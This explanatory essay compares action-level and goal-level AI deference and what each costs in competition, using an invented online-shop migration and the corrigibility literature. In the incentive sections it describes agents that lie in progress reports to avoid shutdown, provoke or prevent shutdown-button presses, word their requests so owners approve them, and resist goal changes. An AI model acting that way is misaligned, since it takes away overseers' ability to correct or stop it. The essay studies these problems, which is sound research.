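# Approving each action or correcting goals: what two kinds of AI deference cost in competition

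## The two kinds of deference and what it means to be competitive

An AI agent is a software system that can act through tools as well as produce text. For example, it can browse the web, run code, edit files, place orders and send payments. Deference is the extent to which an agent gives way to human judgement, and its principal is the person or body it defers to. Developers build deference into agents because an agent may misread an instruction or learn the wrong aims in training, and a person who can refuse, halt or correct it may then limit the damage. But people are slower than software, and critics object that deferential AI will lose to rivals that do not wait for them.

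That objection may be stronger against some kinds of deference than others. Under action-level deference, the AI must get a person's approval before each consequential action. An action is consequential if it has effects outside the AI's workspace that are hard or impossible to undo, so the AI could read a price list without approval but not pay a deposit. Under goal-level deference, the AI chooses its own actions but lets people change its goals or shut it down.

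### Before, during and after an action

Suppose the owner of an online shop tells an agent to move the order system to a new supplier. Much of the work, such as comparing catalogues and drafting messages, is harmless. But the move also takes 600 consequential actions: cancelling standing orders, paying deposits, changing pages that customers can see, giving delivery addresses to the new supplier, and placing the first live orders. (The numbers are invented.) The two forms of deference differ on three questions.

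| Question | Action-level deference | Goal-level deference |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides before an action? | The owner, 600 times | The agent |
| Who can stop it midway? | The owner can refuse the next request; the definition leaves open what happens between requests | The owner, at any moment |
| Who can change the aim afterwards? | The definition leaves this open | The owner, and the agent takes up the new aim |

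The most visible difference is in the first row. At two minutes a request, 600 approvals take 20 hours of the owner's attention, and she takes longer to answer requests that arrive while she is asleep. The agent must also recognise which of its actions are consequential. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) lists this as an open problem. It sorts agents into five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The approver signs off on consequential actions and helps when the agent gets stuck. The observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

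Goal-level deference gives the owner more control than the observer has. If she decides halfway through that perishable goods should stay with the old supplier, the agent has to adopt that change and keep working. With only an off-switch, she would have to either let the agent move those goods too or stop it entirely.

Stopping an agent midway is harder than the table suggests. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how people interrupt running machines, treats interruption as a separate question of what can technically be interrupted, who may interrupt it, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings the system to a safe state. Perez objects that the wording rarely settles who may press the button or what a safe state is. In a chemical plant,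 an abrupt halt can cause the release that the operators wanted to prevent. On a smaller scale, stopping the shop's agent after action 300 could leave the shop with its old contracts cancelled and nobody ready to ship, so the agent would need to stop in a way that lets people take over the unfinished work.

Approving each action does not cover this either, because a single action, such as transferring 40,000 customer records, can run for an hour after the owner approves it.

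Asking for approval of each action also doesn't ensure that an agent will accept correction of its goals. An agent could submit all 600 requests and still resist when the owner concludes that the whole move was a mistake, for instance by wording its later requests so that she approves them. Feng and colleagues raise a similar possibility, in which a misaligned agent gradually talks an inattentive user into approving risky actions. A developer can therefore build an agent with either form of deference, both or neither.

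The two kinds of deference also differ in where they can be implemented. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software that surrounds language models, describes three common ways to involve people in an agent's work. Pre-execution approval pauses the agent before every potentially consequential action. Post-execution review lets it act, then shows a person the result before it continues. Escalation triggers let it run until a risk signal appears, such as an irreversible operation or low confidence. An operator can adjust all three for each task or tool in the harness, the program that wraps the model and carries out its requests to use tools. Action-level deference can therefore come from outside the model, as when the harness holds back a payment until somebody approves it. The harness can also cut off an agent's access, but it can't stop the agent from trying to resist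 correction, and not resisting is a large part of what goal-level deference requires of a capable agent.

### What a corrigible agent must do

An AI is usually called corrigible if it lets its principal correct, modify or shut it down, without resistance or manipulation. The standard reference is *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which starts from the worry that agents that pursue goals have a reason by default to resist correction, because they will usually achieve more of their present goal if they stay switched on and keep it. *Corrigibility* informally defines a corrigible agent as one that at least tolerates attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures or report them, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

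They then narrow the problem to a shutdown button. The model has three steps. The agent takes an action; the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which; the agent takes a final action. The task is to write a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes, and whose expected score the agent maximises) that meets at least five desiderata:

1. The agent has an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
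2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself, or to cause someone else to press it.
4. It has an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its ordinary goal.

None of the five requires the agent to get approval for an action. In the model, the agent makes its first move before the programmers have done anything. The shop's agent could make its 600 moves without asking for approval and still satisfy the list, provided that it shuts down when told to, has done nothing to stop the owner from pressing the button or to cause the owner to press it, and has not set up a helper program that would keep placing orders after the shutdown. The last item on the list even counts against constant asking, because an agent that waits for approval before each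 step pursues its ordinary goal more slowly than it could, unless the goal itself gives weight to asking.

The desiderata require a particular balance of incentives, and a simple example shows why this is difficult. Suppose finishing the move is worth 100 points to the agent and there is a 10% chance that the owner presses the button. Lying in a progress report would halve that chance but make the finished job worth 1 point less. Let c be the value the agent gets from shutting down once the owner has pressed the button.

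- Honest report: 0.90 × 100 + 0.10 × c
- Lying report: 0.95 × 99 + 0.05 × c

The agent does better by lying whenever c is below 81, but raising c to be safe creates the opposite problem. If the agent can spend 1 point on doing something alarming that raises the chance of a press from 10% to 15%, it gains by doing so once c is above 117. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that an agent will sacrifice reward to prevent the press if the reward for shutdown is too low, and to provoke one if it is too high. In this simple case they can remove both incentives by making shutdown worth exactly as much as the best the agent could achieve without a press, which is 100 in the shop. However, they found no proposal that met all five desiderata. The difficulty doesn't depend on how often the agent asks permission.

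### One word for several properties

It would be convenient if "corrigibility" always meant goal-level deference. It doesn't. Writers on alignment use the word for at least five kinds of system, which differ in how much of a good outcome rests on the AI and how much on the people running it:

- a system that follows orders because it is not capable of much else
- a capable system that does not think about the parts of the world it would need to understand in order to resist
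- a system that keeps to bounded tasks and builds only successors that do the same
- a system that regards itself as unfinished and possibly faulty, and so wants people to find the faults
- a system that shares human aims, is unsure of the details, and asks questions and stops on request because people want it to

An agent of the second kind might never ask anyone anything. An agent of the last kind would ask a great deal.

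Published definitions of corrigibility vary just as widely. The narrowest is probably in Hudson's *Simplifying Corrigibility* (2024), which keeps only the absence of resistance to shutdown and treats the other desiderata as useful but separate. Hudson also counts a change of goals as a shutdown, because modifying an AI's goals amounts to shutting it down and replacing it with another. Goal-level deference groups shutdown and goal changes together for the same reason. Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) describes corrigibility as following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. This is close to instruction-following, a design whose central aim is to do what the principal means by an instruction, including later instructions to stop or change. Christiano's essay *Corrigibility* (2018) uses the word "in the broadest possible sense" and includes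 keeping people informed, helping them make better decisions and leaving them in effective control of their resources. *Corrigibility = Tool-ness?* (2024) defines a thing as corrigible exactly insofar as it is useful to think of it as a tool, and its central example is a screwdriver.

Some accounts of corrigibility do require the agent to ask. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, describes an agent that reasons about itself as its programmers would from outside. It recognizes that it may contain mistakes, so it would be dangerous for it to take large, high-impact or strangely new actions "without asking first". The *Corrigibility* entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, lists a milder requirement among its open problems, that an agent should ask when an instruction is ambiguous. An agent like the one Arbital describes would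 stop to ask before at least some of the shop's 600 actions, and to that extent it would share the competitive disadvantage of action-level deference.

A single paper can also move from one kind of deference to the other. Nayebi (2026), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates the five desiderata and offers what he calls the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game, a simple model of an AI and a person who can turn it off. His agent ranks several objectives in strict order of weight. The top one scores +1 for waiting for the human and −1 for anything else, and his first theorem concludes that the best policy always waits when waiting is available. This is action-level deference, which the five desiderata don't mention. The result depends partly on how he sets up the one-round game, in which the agent can wait, shut itself off, or disable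 the off-switch and act. It can't act while leaving the switch live, which is what goal-level deference would look like. The proof therefore shows that this agent waits in a game where the only other way to get anything done is to disable the switch, but not that a corrigible agent has to wait in general.

Because of this spread, readers can learn very little from the claim that "corrigible AI is uncompetitive" unless they know whether the AI needs approval before each action.

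### Asking for approval and predicting it

Asking for approval is also different from predicting it. An approval-directed agent picks the action it predicts its overseer would rate highest, usually without asking. In the shop, it would estimate the owner's verdict on each of the 600 actions and go ahead with whatever scored best. It would send her no requests, so she would lose no time answering them.

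Under the definitions above, predicting approval is not action-level deference, because no person has approved anything. Even an excellent prediction may miss something only the owner knows, such as that she promised the old supplier another month. It is goal-level deference only if the agent also accepts a change of aim and an order to stop. The agent no longer waits for approval, but it is still tied to human judgement because it is limited to what the user would endorse. Arbital's *Act based agents*, which discusses agents that serve their users' short-term preferences, concedes that such agents have only as much foresight as the user.

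### What counts as competitive

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, divides competitiveness into two kinds. A proposal has training competitiveness if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could build AI this way without losing that lead. It has performance competitiveness if the resulting AI can do the jobs that people want advanced AI to do. Hubinger requires competitiveness as well as safety because a proposal to do nothing would otherwise pass, being safe in itself, even though it wouldn't change what other people build.

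The two forms of deference seem likely to make an agent less competitive in different ways. Action-level deference should require little extra training, because a team can put an approval gate on an agent that already exists, but it slows the work. The shop's agent sits idle while the owner reads requests. Goal-level deference lets the agent work at its own pace, but developers must first put effort into producing a model with the right disposition. This is only a first guess, and goal-level deference may also hurt performance. An agent that can only use helpers that also obey shutdown commands has to pass up some that would have been cheaper or quicker.

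The competitiveness cost of deference is the speed, money or capability an AI gives up, against an otherwise equal rival, because it defers. The rival must be otherwise equal because if a deferential agent runs on a weaker model and loses, the loss doesn't show whether deference was responsible. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, and they take one agent through all five of their autonomy levels with the same model, tools, environment and user request. A similar comparison for action-level deference is easy to set up with two copies of the shop's agent and the same 600 actions, with the approval gate on for only one copy.

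A fair comparison is harder for goal-level deference, because the difference is partly inside the model and nobody can remove it by changing a setting. The fair rival is a model built with the same data, computing power and staff, minus whatever its makers would have used to make it accept correction.

For both kinds of deference, the comparison has to cover the whole job, including losses from mistakes. An agent that pays a large deposit to a fraudulent supplier in its first hour has not beaten one that waited until morning for the owner to notice the fraud. But Feng and colleagues point out that users may introduce errors the agent would have avoided alone when the material is too complex for them to follow. We therefore need evidence about particular kinds of work to tell whether deference puts an agent at a disadvantage, and how large that disadvantage is.

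Critics expect an AI that must wait for approval of each consequential action to lose to its competitors. The question is whether an AI that chooses its own actions, but accepts orders to shut down and changes to its goals, would also lose to an otherwise equal rival that accepts neither.

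## The objection: an AI that waits for people loses to one that does not

An early version of the objection came up in an online exchange between the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and a critic of act-based agents, which are AIs designed to serve their users' short-term preferences. Christiano favoured these agents partly because developers could build them without first settling a list of hard philosophical questions. The critic agreed that this was an advantage, but expected act-based agents to compete with fully autonomous AIs. Because these agents depend on humans, they would probably be much weaker than their rivals in one or more of the areas that decide the outcome, which might be warfare, space travel, cooperation, self-improvement, or how fast and creative an AI is overall. The people who relied on them might therefore lose in the long run, even if the agents were safe.

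This objection is hard to answer completely, because one weakness can be enough to lose. An act-based agent could match its rivals at writing software and running companies and still lose if it were slower at cyberwar and cyberwar settled the outcome. But the critic did not estimate how large the weakness would be in any of these areas. The conclusion also depends on the weaker side having no offsetting advantage, such as more computing power or more allies.

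The critic expected some autonomous rivals to be different designs from the start, and others to begin as act-based agents and become fully autonomous because their owners were careless. The owner of the online shop, tired of answering 600 requests, might switch off the approval gate. So the objection applies even without a reckless developer somewhere else, as long as owners each gain a little by asking their agents to wait less.

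Christiano replied that he saw no serious disadvantage for approval-directed agents, which mostly don't wait for an answer. The objection applies most clearly to action-level deference, where the AI has to wait.

### Why people would take themselves out of the loop

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* explains how such a weakness could arise. It compares tool AIs, which supply information and leave people to approve and carry out every action, with agent AIs, which act for themselves. A navigation app that suggests a route is a tool, and a self-driving car is an agent. Gwern expects agents to replace tools because agents are better at acting and because acting makes them more intelligent.

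The argument for letting an AI act without waiting for approval is mainly economic. People who ask for directions usually want to get somewhere and would rather not drive themselves. As an AI improves, the gain from taking the person out of the process grows, until a deferential AI could lose even to one that is worse in other respects but faster or cheaper.

The argument about intelligence is that an agent can choose what to learn from, how long to compute and which experiments to run. For example, researchers who check a trial's results as they come in can often stop after a fraction of the sample that a fixed-size trial would need. This is a good argument against tools but a weaker one against action-level deference, because choosing training data or computing for longer usually has no serious effect outside the AI's workspace, so it doesn't need approval. Waiting would slow the agent's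 learning only where its experiments do have serious effects, as when the shop's agent places trial orders to find out which supplier is reliable.

Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, because it can choose to only communicate, and can do better whenever acting helps. The same reasoning seems to work for approval. An agent that is free to ask can copy one that has to ask, and can skip the request whenever the answer isn't worth the wait. But this is only true if the agent can tell which requests are worth making. Gwern's proof similarly assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when it should stop acting. People want deference from agents whose judgement or aims may be wrong, and those agents may also be wrong about which requests are worth making.

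Other writers also predict that people will choose agents. *AGI isn't just a technology*, an essay on LessWrong, accepts Gwern's arguments and finds it implausible that humanity will collectively stop short of building fully agentic AI. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, notes that AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. However, demand for agents isn't the same as demand for agents that never ask for approval, since the shop's agent is still an agent with its approval gate on.

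In the essay just before *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019) in a series on value learning, Shah gives reasons why people would build AI that pursues goals. One is efficiency. People have goals, and once an AI is much more intelligent than its user, the user probably does best by delegating most or all decisions to it. Another is that a system searching for ways to reach a goal can find methods that nobody had thought of. Shah's example is move 37, an unexpected move by the Go program AlphaGo. Requiring approval could block such methods as well as cause delay, because a person who judged move 37 by the standards of ordinary human play might well have refused it.

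Applied to action-level deference, the objection has four premises:

1. A person stands in the path of every consequential action.
2. People answer slowly compared with an AI, and they don't speed up as AI improves.
3. Some rivals will take the person out of the path.
4. In at least one area that decides the competition, the time or money this saves is enough to win.

### The arithmetic of waiting

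The size of the delay depends on four quantities. Suppose a job consists of n actions and the AI spends a time a on each. It sends a share p of them for approval, and each request adds a delay h. If the agent does nothing else while it waits, the job takes

n(a + p·h)

The same job without approvals takes n·a. Dividing one by the other gives the slowdown, 1 + p·h/a.

All 600 of the shop's actions are consequential, so p is 1. Suppose the agent takes 10 seconds per action and the owner answers each request in a minute, twice as fast as in the earlier example. The job takes 600 × 10 seconds, or 1 hour 40 minutes, without approvals and 600 × 70 seconds, or 11 hours 40 minutes, with them.

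Now replace the model with faster ones and leave the owner as she is:

| AI time per action | Job without approvals | Job with approvals | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1 h 40 min | 11 h 40 min | 7 times |
| 1 second | 10 min | 10 h 10 min | 61 times |
| 0.1 seconds | 1 min | 10 h 1 min | 601 times |

The first upgrade cuts the time for the autonomous job by 90%, but for the approved job by only 13%. The approved job can never take less than ten hours, because the owner still needs 600 minutes however fast the AI becomes. The competitive disadvantage of action-level deference therefore grows as the AI gets faster.

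Gwern makes the same point with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the gain from speeding up one step of a process is limited by the share of time that step takes. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading algorithm's decisions, improving the algorithm can at most double the overall speed. In the shop, the owner accounts for six-sevenths of the time, so even an infinitely fast agent would finish only about 17% more jobs in the same time.

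The slowdown is smaller if most of the agent's actions are harmless, but this helps less as the agent gets faster. Suppose the 600 consequential actions are among 6,000 in total, so that p is 0.1. At 10 seconds per action, the slowdown is then 1.6 times, but it returns to 7 times once the agent is ten times faster. To keep the slowdown to 1%, the original agent could ask about only one action in 600, and the faster one about only one in 6,000.

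The growth isn't guaranteed, because p, h and n may change as well. A more capable agent might propose actions that take the owner longer to understand, which would increase the penalty. It might also get more done with each action, for example by negotiating one contract instead of placing fifty orders, and so send fewer requests. The table shows what happens if AI gets faster and nothing else about the job changes.

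### Running many jobs at once

The formula assumes that the agent is idle until the owner answers. A sensible operator would give it something else to do, or run several agents in parallel. How much this helps depends on what the owner is doing during the minute before she answers.

If she spends the whole minute reading each request, she needs ten hours to get through all 600, even if the agent prepares them all in advance. But if she needs only 15 seconds to read a request and decide, and the other 45 seconds pass before she notices it, she can look after several agents, answering one while the others work or wait.

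Seven approved agents would together finish as many jobs per day as one autonomous agent, since each takes seven times as long. Running more agents makes up for the delay but doesn't reduce the labour per job, which is still 600 × 15 seconds, or two and a half hours, of somebody's attention. Keeping the seven agents busy requires one and a half people reading requests without a break. If the AI becomes ten times faster, matching one autonomous agent requires 61 approved agents and 15 people to read their requests.

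At $30 an hour, approval adds $75 to each job whether the AI is fast or slow. If the computing cost of a job falls from $50 to $5, the approved job goes from 2.5 times the price of the autonomous one to 16 times. These prices are invented too. A rival could then undercut the shop even if customers didn't care about speed.

*A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment*, an essay on making AI safe, distinguishes resource-competitiveness from date-competitiveness. A similar distinction is useful here, because an operator with enough staff can get as much work done by a given date with agents that need approval for each action as with autonomous ones, but has to spend more.

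Organisations can't always find enough people to oversee their machines. Gwern says the US Air Force finds it extremely difficult to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and sees signs that operational pressure is leading the overseers to approve actions without properly reviewing them. If that is right, adding more machines can undermine human control even when an organisation has a large budget and a stated policy of keeping people in the loop. An overseer who approves everything still draws a salary and slows decisions, but provides little protection.

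Running jobs in parallel also doesn't speed up a single job whose steps depend on one another. The shop's agent can't place the first live order until the owner has approved the deposit. A customer waiting for that shop to reopen would still wait 11 hours 40 minutes.

### Where delay decides the outcome

The shop's ten extra hours might not matter. Many jobs involve long waits for banks, laboratories, courts or deliveries, so the AI's own speed makes little difference. Suppose each of the shop's actions has to wait an hour for a supplier's confirmation before the next can start. Adding this outside delay, e, changes the slowdown factor to 1 + p·h/(a + e). With a one-minute approval, the work takes about 1.7% longer, even if the AI becomes ten times faster.

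So Amdahl's law can also support the case for approval. The penalty grows with capability only where the AI's work takes up a large share of the job's total time. One of Gwern's examples of a tool AI sorts chemical structures into likely and unlikely drugs, after which doctors run medical trials on the candidates. A researcher could spend a day approving each candidate and add little to the time the trials already take.

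Driving is at the opposite extreme. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a university working paper, points out that driverless vehicles must be able to make split-second decisions to avoid accidents, with no time to consult a human controller. Even an approval that took five seconds would come too late. Action-level deference would make the product impossible, so carmakers could not adopt it even if they were willing to accept a competitive disadvantage.

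Gwern's main commercial example is high-frequency trading, in which software buys and sells within fractions of a second. He argues that no profitable firm in that business could involve many people in its decisions. This is convincing for individual trades, but someone who works in the industry has described its algorithms as both among the most autonomous AI in use and very constrained in the actions they can take. The firms seem to get their speed by setting limits beforehand. The example shows that approving each trade would be ruinous, but not that the winning systems are free of human control.

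Speed can also lose money. Gwern himself mentions the collapse of Knight Capital, a trading firm, and says that with so few people in the loop it can be hard to find a fault and intervene before the losses mount. Approval can pay for itself by preventing such losses. If there is a 1% chance that the shop's agent makes a $10,000 mistake that the owner would have caught, her approvals save $100 per job on average. That is more than the $75 they cost in labour, so a shop that could tolerate the delay should keep them.

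However, approval also becomes less worthwhile as AI improves. If a better model halves the chance of such a mistake, the approvals save $50 but still cost $75. Eventually the approver may do more harm than good. Gwern traces this change in advanced chess, where people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to check for blunders. Later, players relied mostly on the programs but still added a good deal by choosing among the suggested moves. By around 2007, players increasingly won by exploiting the opposing human's mistakes, including slips of the mouse. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

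Chess favours the argument because the rules are fixed and everyone agrees on who won. But a shop owner may know things that her agent doesn't, and she decides what counts as a good result. Gwern also cites aviation, where human error now accounts for the overwhelming majority of airline accidents. He finds it unclear whether a human pilot improves safety overall. The accident figures alone can't settle that, because they leave out the accidents that pilots prevented.

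The objection is most serious in conflicts, because the opponent sets the deadline. A company may lose a sale if it answers a customer ten hours late, but a defender that takes that long to answer a cyberattack may have nothing left to defend. Even if people could make a better decision in ten hours, it would come too late against an attacker who needs only ten minutes. Gwern expects military competition to push the United States towards fully autonomous drones for this sort of reason, and reports that by 2019 Pentagon papers had begun to discuss autonomous weapons that people would only audit afterwards.

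In ordinary markets, governments can reduce the pressure. If the law required a person's approval for every large payment, the shop's legal competitors would have to wait too, so its owner would lose nothing to them by keeping her approval gate on. Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worries about correlated failures, such as someone hacking a whole fleet of drones, may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to remain. Between hostile states, there may be no authority that could make both sides wait.

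The objection is therefore strong where the AI's speed limits the work, approvals rarely catch a serious mistake, and rivals are free to skip them. It doesn't show that an AI under action-level deference would lose everywhere, but the critic who challenged Christiano needed only one area where it would lose to be decisive, and cyberwar is at least a plausible candidate.

### Taking the person out of every action

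Goal-level deference drops the premise that a person must approve every consequential action. The shop owner may still be slow, and her rivals may still refuse to wait for anyone, but her agent no longer waits for her, so p in the formula is zero. At one second per action, it finishes in 10 minutes, the same as its autonomous rival, and speeding up both agents doesn't open a gap between them.

Her slowness can still delay the job when she chooses to intervene. Suppose she halts it and takes ten minutes to explain that perishable goods should stay with the old supplier. The job then takes 20 minutes instead of ten, plus any time the agent needs to redo work, and that delay could matter a great deal in a race. But the agent waits for one intervention rather than 600 approvals, and it doesn't wait at all on days when she lets it run.

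There are options between approving every action and approving none. Shah discusses an arrangement in which a person decides each day what an agent should do, and the agent plans and acts on its own until the day is over. The agent would wait for a person only once a day. Shah thinks this arrangement could be extremely powerful, though he doesn't claim that it would be safe. He gives a corrigible agent as another example of a system that could be extremely powerful without pursuing long-term goals of its own, but he warns that this depends on how one defines "corrigible" and "goal-directed".

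In the original challenge, the critic also listed cooperation among the areas where dependence on humans might be a weakness, and a reader of Shah's essay suggested a reason unrelated to waiting. Several parties could jointly build an AI, check that its goals fairly combine their own, and then trust it to act for all of them. An AI whose owner can rewrite its goals at any time gives its partners less assurance, even if the owner never delays it.

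## The case that accepting correction costs little

An agent under goal-level deference doesn't wait for approvals, so any competitive disadvantage must come from something else. Corrections take time because a person has to explain what should change and the agent may have to redo work. Building in the disposition to accept corrections could also make an AI worse at its job. Several writers on alignment have argued that these disadvantages are small.

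### Correction as one more instruction

In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, Herd (2024) expects developers to make artificial general intelligence (AGI) follow instructions. Much writing on alignment assumes instead that they would have to give it human values. Herd uses "AGI" to mean AI that pursues goals, understands its own situation and keeps learning by itself.

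One reason to aim for instruction-following is that developers could put off the unsolved problem of specifying human values precisely enough for a very capable system to act on them far into the future. If the system follows instructions, people can work out what they want as they go. Its developers would also stay in control of it, which they are likely to want anyway. A reader of the essay argued that customers won't pay for an AI that works on whatever is best for humanity when they want help with their own projects. Herd agreed that profit is a powerful reason to aim for instruction-following. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), he adds that instruction-following may already be the strongest factor in training, because a company probably wouldn't release a model that often ignored its users.

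If Herd is right, much of the training needed for goal-level deference gives rivals no cost advantage, because they also have to train their models to follow instructions. But a model can be good at doing what customers ask and still be bad at stopping partway through a task when told to.

In Herd's design, the agent's goal covers what its principal has told it to do, would tell it to do now and will tell it to do later. A correction is then just another instruction, and so is an order to stop. When the shop's owner says that perishable goods should stay with the old supplier, the agent has no reason to defend its earlier plan, which mattered only because she had asked for it. The agent only has to learn what people tend to mean by what they say, not what they want deep down. Herd estimates that language models already understood this more than 90% of the time in 2024.

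He calls the design "do what I mean and check", and explains the checking by comparing the agent to a good employee:

- Asked to prepare a set of reports for the first time, the employee repeats back which reports, from what sources and by when.
- Told to increase sales of one product, the employee rules out a strategy that would take sales from another, without needing to ask.
- Even if certain that the boss badly wants a holiday, the employee asks before arranging a month's cover.
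- Told to set up a European division, the employee discusses possible plans before committing to any of them.

The employee checks with the boss when there is real doubt about what an instruction meant, or when a plan would make later instructions hard to follow, such as spending the whole budget on the European division or switching off the phone.

By this standard, the shop's agent might ask which supplier to choose and whether to pay an unusually large deposit, but it wouldn't ask about each change to a web page. Six questions at a minute each would add 6% to the job's length if each action takes 10 seconds, or 60% if each takes one second. Herd also recommends instructing the AGI to check before doing anything consequential, which would exempt harmless steps such as comparing catalogues. But if "consequential" covers everything outside the agent's workspace that is hard to undo, the agent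 would have to ask about each of the 600 actions, which is action-level deference. Developers would therefore have to follow the employee's standard for his argument to support the claim that accepting correction puts an agent at little disadvantage.

Herd concedes that keeping people involved sounds hopeless if the AI thinks millions of times faster than they do. He assumes that progress will be fairly slow, with months or years between roughly human and far superhuman intelligence, and that people will move to higher-level supervision as the AI improves. The assumption of slow progress matters more for checking with people than for accepting their corrections, since an agent with no questions can keep working.

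Some checking with users may even help an agent compete. Another reader complained that AI coding tools often do the wrong thing when they could have asked, so users waste effort guessing how much to explain. A rival that never asked would lose some of those users.

### When the last instruction gets in the way

By 2025 Herd had become less confident that instruction-following would be easy, but more confident that developers would try it. He still thought it would be easier than giving an AI human values.

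Current training rewards a model for carrying out the last instruction it received. A capable agent whose top priority is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop anyone from changing that priority, because it won't fetch the coffee if it gets a new goal. Training a model to obey could therefore produce an agent that resists its next instruction.

Herd's first remedy is to make the agent care most about following future instructions. But an agent that has shut down can't follow any, so it would then have a reason to resist shutdown. He ends up with a ranked list of standing instructions:

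1. Shut down if the principal says so.
2. Stay open to future instructions.
3. Carry out the last instruction.

Under this ranking, the shop's agent could work at full speed until the owner told it to do something else. Writing the list takes almost no effort, but a model might not follow it reliably. Herd says the ranking feels like a clumsy hack, although he notes that current models are fairly good at ranking several goals. He thinks Max Harms's proposal to make corrigibility an AI's only goal would be a better target, but doubts that developers will adopt it.

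The other problem is that developers train for more than instruction-following. Herd lists three other things: predicting text, refusing harmful requests and solving hard problems. He worries particularly about the last, because it pushes a model strongly towards correct answers, which is not the same as serving people. A model that also has a memory can reason about how its goals fit together and keep the conclusions, so its behaviour may change in ways its developers didn't expect.

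Training on hard problems helps make a model useful, so a developer who held back on it to protect the model's willingness to accept correction might fall behind one who didn't, even if accepting correction caused no delay. Herd thinks developers could reinforce instruction-following with internal reviews of the agent's plans and similar methods, at a low "alignment tax" (the performance they would give up for safety), but he offers no measurements of it.

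### An agent that stops because its overseer wants it to

Christiano's 2017 essay on corrigibility had proposed a simpler basis for accepting correction. It describes act-based agents, which serve short-term preferences, including the preference that the agent turn off when the overseer presses the button. Christiano says that turning off for this reason "doesn't require any special machinery".

Christiano is using "special machinery" to mean things such as the delicate balance of incentives that Soares and colleagues were looking for. The shop's agent needed that balance because it gave 100 points to finishing the move, whatever the owner now thought. Christiano's agent puts no fixed value on finishing, so it has no reason to continue once the owner wants the move to stop.

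Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, helps show where the disagreement lies by discussing a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Thornley showed that an agent meeting six conditions will prevent a shutdown whenever it prefers the outcome it expects without one. Five of the conditions are familiar principles of rational choice. The other is that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the shutdown button, not about the tampering itself. Christiano's agent would fail that condition because its overseer would object to the tampering. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when its owner tells it to, even though it would rather eat it.

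Christiano also gives a reason to expect this disposition to become easier to produce as AI improves. An agent needs only a rough understanding of people to predict that they want the off button to work and don't want the agent to lie to them. He also thinks it is easier to judge whether a plan would mislead somebody than to invent a good deception. A more capable agent should make these predictions better. If Christiano is right, accepting correction will become easier to produce as AI improves, even as the delay from approving each action grows relative to the AI's speed.

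Christiano also argues that developers don't have to get the agent's preferences exactly right. An agent that is slightly wrong about what its overseer wants can still tell that the overseer would want the error fixed, so it will accept corrections and try to build successors that understand the overseer better. He describes this as a broad basin of attraction, in which an agent that starts close enough to the right disposition moves closer. He contrasts it with an agent that accepts correction only because doing so serves long-term values it shares with the overseer. If that agent's values differ even slightly from the overseer's, it may have a reason to resist.

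This could save developers a lot of work, but Christiano admits that his account isn't formal. His confidence that the agent can predict its overseer applies mostly to situations like those in training. He also concedes that learned corrigibility is vulnerable when the learning itself fails in an unfamiliar situation, and can't be the only protection against such failures. According to Hudson's *Simplifying Corrigibility*, the main objection to expecting corrigibility by default is that an agent might give up some of it in the short term to get more of what it values in the long term. Christiano's agent avoids this only if training gives it short-term preferences. He may be right that it needs no special machinery, but developers still wouldn't know how much training is enough.

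### The arithmetic of correction

The cost of the corrections themselves is easier to estimate. Suppose again that a job consists of n actions and the AI spends a time a on each. Suppose also that the owner makes k corrections during the job. Each takes t of her time, during which the agent waits, and forces the agent to redo r actions. The job then takes

n·a + k(t + r·a)

If no one corrects it, an AI that accepts corrections to its goals completes n actions, each lasting time a, in n·a, the same as a fully autonomous rival. If every action needs approval, and each approval adds a delay h, the total time is n(a + h).

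In the shop, the job takes 600 actions (n = 600). Suppose the owner makes two corrections, each of which takes 60 seconds and causes the agent to redo 50 actions. At 10 seconds per action, the corrections add 2 × (60 + 500), or 1,120 seconds, to a 6,000-second job, making it 19% longer. At one second per action, they add 220 seconds to a 600-second job, making it 37% longer. The table compares these delays with the delay from a one-minute approval of every action.

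| AI time per action | No human involvement | Two corrections | Approval of every action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1 h 40 min | 1 h 59 min | 11 h 40 min |
| 1 second | 10 min | 13 min 40 s | 10 h 10 min |
| 0.1 seconds | 1 min | 3 min 10 s | 10 h 1 min |

Corrections take far less time than approvals at every speed. At 10 seconds per action, approving everything would be faster only if the owner had to make more than 64 such corrections.

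Corrections also cost less in labour. At $30 an hour, two minutes of the owner's attention costs $1, compared with $75 for approvals that each take her 15 seconds to read. If the computing for the job costs $50, the corrections and the redone work raise the total to about $59. If computing gets ten times cheaper, they raise it from $5 to about $7.

However, the relative delay still grows as the AI gets faster. Dividing the formula by n·a gives a slowdown of

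1 + k·r/n + k·t/(n·a)

The middle term is the redone work, which stays at 17% in the example because a faster agent also redoes work faster. The last term, the owner's time, rises from 2% at 10 seconds per action to 20% at one second and 200% at a tenth of a second. Amdahl's law therefore applies to goal-level deference as well, but the owner's part of the job takes two minutes instead of ten hours, however fast the agent is, and no time if she makes no corrections.

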